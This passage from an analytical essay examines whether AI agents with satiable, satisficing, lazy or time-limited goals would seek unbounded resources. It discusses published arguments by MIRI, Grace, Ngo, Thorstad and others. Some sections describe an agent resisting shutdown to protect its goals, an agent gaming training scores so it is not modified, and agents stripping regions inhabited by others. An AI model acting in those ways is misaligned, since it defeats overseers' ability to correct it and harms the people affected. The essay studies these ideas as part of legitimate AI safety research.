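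Wanting more is different from trying to get it, though. Suppose an eater gets a utility of 1 from being well fed and another 0.001 if it gains all the remaining resources in the universe. If someone offers it those resources for nothing, it will take them. If it has to make an attempt that might fail, its choice depends on what failure would cost. Not trying is worth 1, and trying is worth the following:

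| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Value of trying if failure costs the agent its food | Value of trying if failure is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5005 | 1.0005 |
| 99% | 0.99099 | 1.00099 |
| 99.9% | 0.999999 | 1.000999 |
| 99.95% | 1.0005 | 1.0010 |

If failure is harmless and trying takes no effort, the agent tries however small its chance of success. If failure would mean losing its food, it tries only if 1.001 times the chance of success is more than 1, so the chance must exceed about 99.9%. If failure is harmless but trying takes effort that the agent counts as a loss of 0.0005, it needs a better than even chance.

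The mixed-goals argument therefore shows what the agent prefers, but the agent would act on this preference only if expansion were safe and took few resources. Defenders of the argument think a superintelligence would meet both conditions. It could send out probes using few resources, and it might be so much more capable than anyone who could stop it that a chance of success above 99.9% would be realistic. A system with the same goals that was only slightly more capable than its opponents would not try to expand.

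MIRI's *Learning to Want* explains that an AI "wants" an outcome, in the book's sense, if it reliably steers the world towards that outcome, whether or not it feels anything. By this standard, an eater that never sees a safe opportunity doesn't yet want the universe, even though its utility function ranks having the universe above not having it.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI system's unintended preferences when these are easy to satisfy, so that the system has less reason to work against the developers. But it acknowledges that this would stop being enough once such systems were vastly more powerful than humanity. It also warns that satisfying these preferences might in some circumstances leave a system motivated mainly by more ambitious ones. This could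 happen with the eater, because once it is full, the only thing it can still improve is its 0.001.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to that of chimpanzees. Most people who destroy chimpanzee habitat have nothing against chimpanzees. They want land and wood, and they can take more land without giving up what they already have. Similarly, an agent that could use distant stars would not have to give up the Earth to do so.

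This argument assumes that the agent's utility is the sum of its scores on each goal. Suppose instead that its utility is the *smaller* of two scores, one for food, which cannot go above 1, and one for resources, which can rise without limit. Once both scores have reached 1, more resources can't increase its utility, because the food score can't rise any further. With this rule, one satiable goal is enough to make the whole set satiable. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say why an AI would add its scores together, although people do often trade one good for another in roughly this way. An agent that used the smaller score would refuse any such trade that reduced its lower score.

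### A car that has to be red

An agent with a single satiable goal might still be unsure whether it had achieved that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. They think it would find some way to use extra energy to become more certain that the car was red. Soares had made the same argument about the enchanted broomstick in a 2017 talk, which is on the Future of Life Institute's site.

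How many resources the agent uses to make sure the car is red depends on what else it could do with them. Suppose a red car has a utility of 1, there is a 1% chance that the car is not red, and each unit of resources the agent uses halves that chance.

| Units spent | Remaining chance of failure | Gain from the latest unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.031% | 0.00031 |
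| 6 | 0.0156% | 0.000156 |
| 7 | 0.0078% | 0.000078 |

If the agent could gain 0.0001 by using a unit of resources elsewhere, it stops after six units, because the seventh would gain it only 0.000078. If it has no other use for its resources, it never stops. An agent with only one goal is therefore the most obsessive about it.

But an agent that stops working on the car may still take more of the universe. If the 0.0001 is what a unit would add to a second goal, such as building statues, the agent will spend its seventh unit on statues and may well want an eighth. It stops acquiring resources only if the 0.0001 is a downside of getting them, such as effort it dislikes or a risk to something it values. Like the argument about mixed goals, the leftover-doubt argument depends on expansion being easy and safe.

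More checking might also do harm. An inspector could scratch the paint, and a machine built to guard the car could run into it. If each extra unit of checking had a 0.00001 chance of ruining the car, the agent would stop after nine units, because the tenth would reduce its doubt by slightly less than that. This is compatible with Bostrom's account, since leaving the car alone would then have the highest expected utility. He would presumably reply that a capable agent could find safer ways to check, such as watching the car from a distance and spending its other resources on computers to analyse the pictures.

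The halving rule also favors the argument, because it assumes that more resources always help. They might not reduce some doubts. If the agent thinks there is a one in a million chance that it is in a simulation it can't detect, adding cameras won't change that. Once it had dealt with every doubt it could do something about, it would have no reason to gather more resources. The agent will go on forever only if it thinks there is always some chance, however small, that more resources would reveal or prevent a mistake. This is more plausible for a very cautious reasoner, which can always suspect that a bigger computer would find something it had missed.

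### Guarding something for ever

Even if the agent were certain that the car was red today, someone might paint it blue tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent with one thing to defend until the end of time would prefer to use the universe's resources to defend it, in case distant aliens arrived millions of years from now. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent that cared only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build stronger defences around it.

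The value of defending the car depends heavily on how long it has to last. Suppose the car has a one in a million chance of being lost each year, and better defences would halve that risk. Over ten years, the defences raise its chance of survival by only about 0.000005. Over a million years, they raise it from about 37% to about 61%. An agent that needed the car to stay red only until Friday would have little reason to build the defences, but one planning for a million years might think them well worth the effort.

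If the agent counts every year in which the car is red, its demand for defences can grow as it gets more of them. With a risk of one in a million a year, the car will last a million years on average. If each unit of resources halves the risk, the first unit adds a million years to that average and the second adds two million. With leftover doubt, by contrast, each unit was worth half as much as the one before, so lasting defence is potentially the strongest of the three arguments. The doubling can't continue for ever, because the agent will eventually run out of either usable energy or ways to reduce the risk.

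An agent might instead want the car to stay red for ever and give no credit for anything less. If any fixed yearly risk remains, however small, the car will almost certainly be lost eventually, so halving the risk doesn't help this agent. It has reason to build defences only if it might be able to reduce the yearly risk towards zero fast enough for the car to have some chance of lasting for ever.

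Bostrom argues that an agent that discounts the future at a fixed rate, so that each year counts for slightly less than the one before, would still have no date at which to stop expanding. The resources it would gain from a probe launched 100 million years from now are worth almost nothing to it today, but so are the resources it would spend on the launch, because the same discount applies to both.

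Discounting could still prevent the agent from starting. The agent uses resources at launch and gets a return only later, so discounting reduces the value of the return more. If each year counts for 1% less than the previous one and a probe takes 1,000 years to bring back resources, it has to bring back about 23,000 times what the launch used. Bostrom allows for this with the phrase "modulo a constant factor". A self-copying probe might bring back far more than that, so a discount of this size wouldn't necessarily stop the agent. A steeper discount might, since at 5% a year the return would have to be more than 10²² times what the launch used.

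The lasting-defence argument also works only if there is some chance of an attack that more matter would help to repel, and if expanding would not make an attack more likely. The second condition is far from obvious, because a civilisation that turned its galaxy into fortifications would be easier to notice than one that kept quiet, and its neighbours might take the fortifications for preparations to invade. The agent would also have to trust whatever it sent out as guards. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it from within, as a world government might avoid anything that made rebellion easier. A fleet of intelligent guards that had spent ten million years on the far side of the galaxy might be such a technology.

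Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion is about an agent without rivals. He writes that when an agent is unsure whether other powerful agents exist, strategic considerations that nobody yet fully understands complicate its reasons to expand, and that these may be important qualifications to his examples. An agent that worries about aliens is in this position. Possible rivals give it a reason to build defences, but they also make it harder to predict whether expanding would be the safest way to protect the car.

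### Accepting "good enough"

The arguments about doubt and defence assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. A *satisficer* instead accepts any action that is good enough, like a broomstick that settles for a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) describes a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose target is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it has met its target and has no reason to make an eleventh or count the ten again.

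Armstrong argues that such an agent could still become a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so its decisions are at least as good as a satisficer's. A satisficer with a plan for reaching its target could therefore turn itself into a maximiser, which would carry out that plan or a better one. This is the easier way to reach the target if the plan is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents would penalise it for being a maximiser.

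This shows only that becoming a maximiser would be good enough for a satisficer, not that satisficers *want* to become maximisers, as the title claims. Several commenters made this objection. A satisficer that can already reach its target gains nothing it cares about by changing.

A commenter called BruceyB replied with a case in which it does have to change. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns these down she gets 10. Sally knows she will accept the 9, because they meet her target, so her expected result is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she first made herself a maximiser, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, and her expected result would be exactly 9. That meets her target, so she rewrites herself.

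The example is correct, but 9 is also the highest expected result possible in this game, so Sally has to maximise to meet her target. With a target of 8.5, she could have stayed as she was. Even with a target of 9, she wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a plan for the whole game in advance and stick to it. Armstrong accepted this and concluded that a satisficer that could commit itself this way would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. Another commenter added that such a satisficer could still choose any plan that met its target.

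That freedom is itself a problem, because the definition doesn't specify which satisfactory plan the agent should choose. Suppose that one in every hundred satisfactory plans involves creating a maximiser, and the agent picks among them at random. After a hundred independent decisions, there is a 63% chance that it will have created one. The change is also hard to reverse, because a maximiser has reason to protect its goal and remain a maximiser, while a satisficer has no reason to remain a satisficer. MIRI's *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of the supplement, makes the same point, saying that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium".

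Armstrong kept working on the definition. The posts LessWrong lists under *Satisficer* include his *Satisficers' undefined behaviour* and *Defining a limited satisficer*, both from 2015.

One of several repairs researchers have tried is to cap the number of paperclips that count, instead of accepting any plan whose expected number is high enough. To show the difference, a commenter on Armstrong's post gives the example of a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept the gamble, even though it would almost certainly get nothing. An agent that maximised expected paperclips but counted no more than nine would much prefer nine for certain. But this agent is still a maximiser, with a cap on its utility, so the leftover-doubt argument applies to it, and it will keep checking its nine paperclips for as long as checking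 has no downside.

Another fix is to require the agent to keep its expected utility above the target. But as one participant in the discussion observed, the agent could do this by blinding itself or switching itself off once it had reached the target, so that no new evidence would lower its expectations.

Quantilization addresses the choice among satisfactory plans. The agent starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as those a person might try, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the best tenth. If one in a million of the original plans is disastrous, the chance of picking a disastrous one is at most one in 100,000. Over a thousand such choices, that chance could reach about 1%. A comment on *Laziness in AI* objects that such a system could do nothing particularly complex or clever, and that some chance of catastrophe would remain. Its developers would also still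 have to give it the right goal.

*Lazy AI*, a proposal on LessWrong, would reward a system both for completing its task well enough and for then staying dormant until someone gave it another instruction. This gives the system a reason to stop. But a system that valued staying dormant for as long as possible might first take steps to protect its dormancy. Whether it did would depend on how long the reward lasted and whether taking those steps counted as failing to stay dormant.

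### Why laziness might not last

In MIRI's *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the objection about satisficers to agents that dislike effort. They ask the reader to imagine a very lazy person who sees a way to create a much harder-working servant. Someone who hated work would be eager to create one. Even someone who simply wanted to finish a job and then stop might find creating the servant about as easy as doing the job. A commenter on Armstrong's post raised a similar worry, that a satisficer might build a resource-gathering helper that kept working after its maker was satisfied.

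The lazy person might not want a servant that would do anything to get the dishes clean, though, because it could make the house unpleasant to live in. A person who also cares about peace and quiet should want a servant with limits. But a lazy agent has reason to set limits only to protect things it cares about. If it cares only about the dishes, it has no reason to mind what else the servant does.

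Laziness also limits an agent's effort more than its results, because, as MIRI points out, an agent with more intelligence and resources can achieve more with the same effort. With an hour's work, a person might tidy a desk, while a superintelligence might build a fleet of probes. MIRI also describes a couple of conversations with people who said at first that they had no vast ambitions. It asked them to imagine a friendly genie that would give them what they really wanted and warn them honestly about side effects, and then asked whether they could be talked into wiping out malaria. Someone who says yes had a large wish all along. This is a good reply to people who overlook their own altruism, but it is no reason to think that an agent without such a wish would acquire one when offered the genie's help.

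MIRI's main argument is that training would favour persistent planning. It expects developers to want persistent systems because they are more useful and profitable. MIRI's *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* adds that the tendency to do useful work is hard to separate from the tendency to persevere, especially in difficult tasks such as developing medical cures. Even if a large international project spent heavily on penalising AI systems for doing too much, MIRI predicts that the result would be a superficial fix, because it thinks that planning to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning to push it a little, not too hard, and never build anything else that pushes harder.

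MIRI presents this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, and describes its arguments about lazy people and mixed preferences as simplifications of it. It reports no experiment that compares the two kinds of planning. An experiment on present-day systems might not settle the matter, since MIRI accepts that training could produce a system that acted lazy, or even was lazy to some extent. It predicts that the laziness would disappear later, once the system could cure cancer, reflect on its own goals and change itself.

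## The view that goals can stay small

The view opposed to MIRI's is that being capable doesn't make an agent's goals larger in scale. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo accepts that resources and survival help with a wide range of final goals, but argues that this leads to dangerous power-seeking only under two conditions. The agent's final goals must be large enough in scale for power to help with them, and the agent must keep pursuing power even when this leads to extreme outcomes. An agent that fails even one of these conditions could be extremely intelligent and still leave most of the world alone.

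Ngo treats scale as one of six traits that make an agent goal-directed. The others are awareness of being part of the world, planning, judging plans by their outcomes, internal unity and flexibility. An agent can have a lot of one trait and little of another, so a brilliant planner might care only about small events nearby. Ngo thinks superintelligent systems might be even less focused on large-scale goals than people are, though he also thinks goals learned in a small setting could generalise to a much larger one.

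Ngo argues that humanity's conquest of the planet didn't require anyone to plan centuries ahead. It was enough for many people to invent a slightly better tool or explore slightly further than their parents had. This makes small goals more plausible in a clever species, even though the conquest looks like evidence against them. It also means that a species whose members have small goals can still take over at the expense of other species.

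### Getting a coffee

In an online discussion, Ngo illustrated the second condition with someone who wants a coffee. Ordering ten coffees instead of one might raise the chance of getting one by 1%. The person might decide against it to save money, or they might think of the task as "get a coffee" and never consider how to maximize the chance of getting one. Some people treat all their goals this way, and Ngo asks why an AI system couldn't do the same.

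The price of coffee explains most of this example. If a coffee is worth $5 to the person and costs $3, nine extra ones cost $27 and add five cents of expected value (1% of $5), so a strict maximiser would also order one. Ngo's other explanation makes a difference only if the extra coffees are free and no trouble to anyone. Even then, most people would probably order just one, which suggests that they don't think about coffee as a maximiser would.

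Ngo says that coffee is not important enough for people to extend a goal about it beyond its usual setting. People might extend a goal about a heart drug. A critic could answer that an agent with only one final goal has nothing more important to think about, so it would treat its coffee as people treat the heart drug.

Another participant pointed out that humans were never trained to launch rockets but did so anyway, and that an agent might likewise seek power without being trained to. Ngo replied that developers can't just give a system the context-free goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis. They have to reinforce some behaviour, and the goals the system learns depend on the setting in which they do this. He added that common sense is useful for almost any task, so it might be hard to train a capable system that lacked it.

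### Is the universe worth the trouble?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar argument about effort. She wants some good romance, and she accepts that owning the universe would help with this if it took no effort or resources. But taking over the universe would require an enormous amount of both, so she finds the idea laughable for almost any human goal. Whether it is an agent's best plan depends on how much it would help and how much it would require, and she thinks the answer is nearly always no.

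An AI system would probably find it easier than Grace would to defeat humanity and survive without it. She asks whether it would be so much easier that a laughable plan becomes the best one available. She imagines superintelligent systems trying to increase Amazon's market share, more or less within the law. People buy incredible amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it is too much, but killing everyone never looks like the best strategy.

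Grace also points out that a player who mainly wants to win a timed game of chess would be foolish to use up their time acquiring resources that might improve their chess. She thinks developers may have little reason to train systems to care about the very distant future, because people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead.

Grace also doubts that useful systems would pursue their goals as thoroughly as a maximiser. No physical system can do all the calculations that perfect maximisation requires, so every real agent falls short of it, and an ordinary thermostat falls very far short. A better thermostat might open and close the windows, and a nearly perfect one might renovate the house, fund research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 °F. Customers would mostly want something in between. A robot made of thousands of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move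 north", could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier. She compares this with employers, who often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

Some critics of Grace's essay agree that systems with narrow aims could exist but think they wouldn't matter, because the most ambitious systems would decide what happened. If each of 1,000 independent systems had a one in 500 chance of having a large goal, the chance that at least one did would be about 86%. Critics also note that humans are not strict maximisers and have still wiped out many species. They argue that a clever human mind running 1,000 times faster, without boredom or tiredness, could easily do many things that people find too hard.

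The argument about speed is the most direct answer to Grace because it concerns how hard a takeover would be, though nobody has reliably estimated that difficulty. The argument about the most ambitious system needs the further premise that one such system could overcome all the others. The extinct species show that agents can do great harm in pursuit of fairly small goals, but not that those goals would grow.

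### How an appetite works

The goals in Grace's examples are small because bigger plans would take too much trouble. An appetite can be small even when getting more takes no effort. Keramati and Gutkin's model shows why, because it rewards an animal for each unit it moves closer to its set level. If the set level is 100 and the animal is at 70, it is rewarded for gaining the next 30 units but not for going past 100.

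| Amount gained | New level | Distance from 100 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 30 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| 50 | 120 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 130 | 30 | 0 |
| 80 | 150 | 50 | −20 |

The best possible meal is a gain of 30. Gaining 50 is less rewarding than gaining 20 because it overshoots. An animal that could eat a thousand times as much without effort would have no reason to.

The flaw in this simple version is that an animal earns 20 for eating 20 units of food whether it is slightly too hungry or starving. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a more general formula, which also covers several needs at once. They raise each need's distance from its set level to a power *n*, add the results and take the *m*-th root, with *n* greater than *m* and *m* greater than 1. The result is the drive. For example, if *n* is 4, *m* is 2 and food is the only need, the drive is the distance squared.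 An animal that is 30 short then earns 900 − 100 = 800 from a meal of 20, while one that is 20 short earns only 400.

With this formula, one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. An animal that is 30 short of food and has no other need gets a reward of 900 for eating its fill. If it is also 40 short of water, its drive is about 1,836 before the meal and 1,600 after it, so the reward for the same meal is only about 236 and the animal has much less reason to eat.

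The animal in the model must also discount the future. Suppose one animal at 70 eats 30 units straight away. Another lets itself fall to 20, which loses it 50 units of reward, and then eats 80 units. Without discounting, both get a total reward of 30, although the second has nearly starved. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, the second animal gets only −50 + 72 = 22, so eating straight away is better. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that maximises reward also minimises the discounted total distance from the set levels. They compare it to a walk over hills by someone who wants to be as low as possible, and who should therefore go downhill at once and stay at the bottom for as long as they can.

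### A maximiser in disguise?

That proof could be used against the idea that appetites are modest, since an animal that minimises a total over its whole future is maximising something. The same is true of artificial versions. The agent in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* chooses actions to maximise the discounted sum of all its future rewards.

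Critics of small goals see a dilemma for agents with appetites. If such an agent tries to make future imbalance less likely, or to stay in balance for longer, they say it is really an unbounded maximiser, because it can always improve its odds a little. If it doesn't, they say it is weak, because powerful agents can steer distant parts of the world into a state they have chosen, and an agent that only corrects each imbalance as it arises will never get good at this. The critics accept that a skilled designer might combine a powerful planner with small goals. They don't think a crude process such as natural selection would, because a process that produced such unambitious agents would also fail to give them advanced planning skills.

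Defenders of appetites reply that an agent can plan without maximising. It could predict what its sensors will show, act if the prediction is outside an acceptable range, and stop once the prediction is back inside it. Such an agent tries to lower the risk of imbalance when that risk is too high, but does not try to minimise it. They also point to ordinary people and institutions. A landlord wants rent to pay for food, comfort and status, and might stop letting the house if he had enough of all three. A party in an election needs more votes than its opponent and has much less use for additional votes beyond that.

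Critics answer that many people do keep seeking money, power and security, and that those who don't tend to accomplish little. Some defenders concede part of this, since a few companies seem to keep pursuing resources just as strongly however much they acquire.

The dilemma also depends on an ambiguity in the word "maximiser". Suppose the animal in Keramati and Gutkin's model gives each day 10% less weight than the day before, has only one need and can never be more than 30 units from its set level. All the hunger it could suffer after the hundredth day then adds up to less than 0.01 units in today's terms, so it would not accept even one extra unit of hunger today to prevent all of it. The animal is a maximiser, but it has almost no interest in next year. It might still protect its distant future if doing so required no sacrifice and carried no risk, because of the same leftover doubt that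 makes the broomstick fetch more water.

### Plans with a limited horizon

An agent could also ignore everything more than a set time ahead. Suppose an eater tries to avoid hunger over the next 30 days, and each morning the window moves forward by a day. A greenhouse would take 40 meals' worth of supplies to build and would then produce one meal a day. The eater won't build it, because the greenhouse would produce only 30 meals within the window. If it took only 20 meals' worth to build, the eater might well build it. This agent can plan very skilfully for a month, so it isn't weak, even though it doesn't care about the whole future.

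A limited horizon restricts an insatiable goal much less. Suppose a benefactor cares only about happiness over the next 30 days, and its resources double every ten days if it invests them. Its best plan is to invest for most of the month and spend everything at the end. But each morning the end of the month has moved a day further away, so it invests again and never reaches the day it planned to spend. After a year its resources have doubled 36 times, to about 69 billion times their original size, although it never looked more than a month ahead.

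The eater would stop investing once it was sure enough of its food for the month. Its horizon and appetite limit it together, and a horizon alone might limit it very little. More capable agents might also fit larger projects into 30 days, so a horizon that rules out conquering the galaxy may not rule out conquering a city.

An agent's appetites can also limit one another. An agent that wants food, sleep, warmth and quiet would lose some of the last three by guarding its food all night. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that researchers should study agents with several such goals. It objects to the usual assumption that an agent maximises one measure over unlimited time, which is mathematically convenient but can give pathological results.

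Competing needs restrain an agent only if getting more would interfere with them. If the eater could build a silent robot to guard the larder, it would get the extra security without losing sleep. Simple drives also may not stay simple. A post in *ricraz's Shortform* suggests that low-level rules of thumb may combine into higher-level agents that choose actions by their consequences.

### Goals that change with the situation

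Another possibility is that an agent's final goals depend on the situation it is in. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, describes a structure that people often take for granted when discussing AI risk. The agent has one final goal that nothing it learns or thinks can change, and an outermost process, the "wrapper", decides which of the agent's abilities to use in pursuit of that goal. The follow-up, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), calls such agents wrapper-minds.

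nostalgebraist points out that the wrapper does not explain why such an agent is good at anything. If the agent wins at chess, this is because some part of it is good at trying to win at chess, and wanting paperclips is no help in finding a good move. Humans became far more capable than other apes without having a wrapper. Their goals change over time, and they often welcome the change. nostalgebraist can plan across many areas of life without any single goal directing all the planning, and asks why an artificial agent couldn't be the same. If it could, the critics' dilemma would be wrong to assume that great planning skill requires a large and permanent goal.

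One reply under *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* goes further, suggesting that learning systems tend to have a range of possible goals that depends heavily on the situation and shifts as they encounter new ones. Such an agent might start a project to settle the galaxy and lose interest before finishing it. This is only a partial protection, because some projects don't need the agent's lasting interest. If Bostrom is right that a single self-copying probe could settle much of the universe, settlement could continue even if the agent lost interest after launching the probe.

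There are many more possible changeable goals than fixed ones, and some people argue that this makes changeable goals more likely. Suppose an agent regards each of ten possible outcomes as either good or bad. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to divide the outcomes. If the agent can divide them differently in each of three situations, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion. An agent chosen at random would almost certainly have goals that varied. But neither designers nor natural selection choose agents at random, so the count is weak evidence about the agents that would actually exist.

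### Would training create a fixed goal?

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that selection pushes agents towards a single goal. Suppose a training process scores an agent by a rule R and adjusts the agent slightly whenever it does badly. If the agent always faces the same few situations, a set of habits is enough, just as a calculator can do arithmetic without wanting anything. If it faces many complex and unfamiliar situations, every habit will sometimes lead to a low score. The post concludes that the only reliable way to do well is to aim at R itself.

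It then argues that the agent would care about nothing else. In some training situations the agent will have very few resources, so any effort it puts into other goals, and any resources it fails to gather, will lower its score. Each time this happens, the process weakens the goals that got in the way and strengthens the tendency to gather resources for R. The post accepts that this process might stop halfway, as it may have with humans, but claims it would keep pushing in the same direction.

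A commenter objects that an agent that wants something quite different from R could still earn high scores, if it understands that doing so will stop the training process from changing it. Its scores would not distinguish it from an agent that wants R. The commenter also worries that the argument is circular. If someone describes a well-trained agent that doesn't pursue R, a defender can always say that its training was not diverse enough, but then "diverse enough" just means "diverse enough to produce agents that pursue R".

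They also disagree about what unfamiliar situations require. The post's author replies that an agent cannot memorise a habit for every situation, so it needs a part that invents new ones. Training, on this view, would build that part to serve R and put it in charge of the rest. The commenter agrees that a capable agent needs such a part but sees no reason for it to be in charge. An agent with many drives could use it in unfamiliar situations and then return to its usual habits. By this stage the author no longer insists on a fixed wrapper and says the inventing part might emerge from many competing drives.

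Even if the post were right about all of this, it would show how single-mindedly the agent pursues R, but not how much of space and time R covers. R might reward keeping one room at 23 °C until this evening. An agent that cared only about that score would gain little from having electricity tomorrow. It would gather resources only as far as they improved the score, which is the same condition Omohundro attached to his chess player.

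### What consistency requires

An agent's goals can change with the situation without making the agent inconsistent. For example, an agent can consistently prefer tea at breakfast and coffee after lunch, because the time of day can be part of what it has preferences about. Such an agent need not waste resources as inconsistent agents do, like the driver who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago. The usual theorems show that if an agent's preferences over some set of options are consistent, a utility function can describe them. They do not restrict what the options are or require the agent to care about every difference between them.

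A chess program that considers only legal moves can be far better at chess than any human, yet it never tries to hack its opponent's computer or even distract them. If the program is indifferent between outcomes that have the same result on the board, someone could repeatedly give it a galaxy and take it away without making it worse off by its own standards. The argument from waste therefore gives it no reason to start caring about galaxies.

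An agent can also have preferences about its own actions. For example, an automated trader could be built to copy another trader that cares only about profit. It scores 1 for making the same trade when that trade is legal, 1 for not trading when the profit-seeker would break the law, and 0 for anything else. Its preferences are consistent, and it makes nearly as much money as the profit-seeker if most good trades are legal, but it has no reason to commit fraud. An agent could even keep some circular preferences and avoid a guaranteed loss by refusing any trade that, together with its earlier trades, would cause one.

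Grace argues that agents that try to remove inconsistencies in their preferences need not become maximisers. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. But lowering oranges to the value of pears means that it now prefers bananas to oranges. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a circle. Grace guesses that most such repairs would help more than this one, but she doesn't know of any guarantee.

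These examples show that small goals are logically possible, but not that they are likely or safe. The chess program might be harmless only because it can only consider legal moves. If its goal is to win, and someone gives it an internet connection and the ability to plan with it, hacking the opponent could become the best way to win. The program would then have a much greater effect on the world without any change in its goal.

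The trader's goal is about its own behaviour, so giving it more options doesn't have quite this effect. But if it wants to make as many correct decisions as possible over its lifetime, it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, provided it can do this without making an incorrect decision. It has no such reason if it cares only about the decision in front of it.

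## Whether caring about one place means leaving the rest alone

An agent that cares about only one place may still need materials from elsewhere, which could bring it into conflict with others. For example, a gardener who cares only about the garden may need timber from outside it to build a fence.

The physicist Frank Tipler has claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to test claims like this.

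### A universe divided into regions

The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. That action and the region's current state determine its next state.

Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, which can include technology as well as matter and energy. At each step, the agent divides as much of its resources as it likes among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions are possible there. An action may use up the share, return it or return more. The model can also represent space travel by making the agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until the agent has acquired and spent the resources needed to get there.

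The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state of region i when the agent halts. The agent knows exactly what its actions will do and picks a plan with the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if that region's term is the same in every state. An agent that cares only about its home is therefore indifferent to every other region.

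Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if every action in it returns at least the resources it used, and at least one action also yields something new. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later generate at least that much. But the example doesn't fit their formal definition, which requires each separate action to return what it used, because making a panel doesn't return any energy by itself. A looser definition that allowed later actions to return the resources would probably work too, provided they did so in time.

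Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and let u be the most it can achieve in the other regions without drawing anything from i. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes new resources from region i if there is a cheap lunch there, and a plan for the other regions, that meet three conditions:

- the cheap lunch uses only resources that the plan for the other regions leaves free;
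- at every step, the cheap lunch yields enough to supply that plan;
- that plan achieves more than u.

The proof is that if the agent takes nothing from region i, it gets at most u from the other regions, whereas the two plans together get it more than u. Because the agent is indifferent to region i's state, that region adds the same amount to the total either way.

Indifference therefore gives a region no protection, because the agent loses nothing by damaging it and even a tiny gain elsewhere is enough reason to do so. Mild concern may not protect the region either, since the result still holds if the plan for the other regions beats u by more than the largest difference that region i's state could make to the agent's utility.

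Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore reply to Tipler that an agent wouldn't leave Earth alone just because the asteroid belt has more energy. An agent with a use for both would take both, unless stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded. They find such a loss implausible, because each square metre of land gets roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

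The theorem is weaker than this answer suggests. It guarantees at least one action that yields new resources, and putting up a single solar panel might count. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the argument for an AI catastrophe requires much more than this, since many agents would have to pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

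In the regions model, concern for other people's welfare would be part of the term for the region where they live. If that term can vary enough, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will interfere. The model can't represent a scruple about stealing itself, because the agent cares only about outcomes. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects artificial agents to lack such scruples has to argue for it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he concludes that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe.

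### Burning bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy universe in which the agent does strip a whole region. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, possibly with more weight on some regions than others.

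Suppose the agent's home is 0000, another region is 1011, and the agent cares only about its home. Using its home alone, it can burn two bits to flip the other two, which leaves XX11 and a utility of 2. If it instead burns all four bits in the other region, leaving XXXX there, it has enough energy to turn its home into 1111, which has a utility of 4. It burns the other region's 1s as readily as its 0 because it gives no weight to 1s there.

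Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent will burn all the bits in such a region, or all but one, as long as the other regions start with at least as many 0s as this region has bits. The agent burns this many because it has enough 0s at home to use them. If its home had started as 1101, it would have needed to burn only one bit in the other region and would have gained nothing from burning the remaining three.

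An agent that gives some weight to the other region also interferes with it. Every optimal plan leaves at most one 0 there, because the agent burns the others or turns them into 1s. Either change would disappoint anyone who lived there and liked the original pattern.

### When the home region is full

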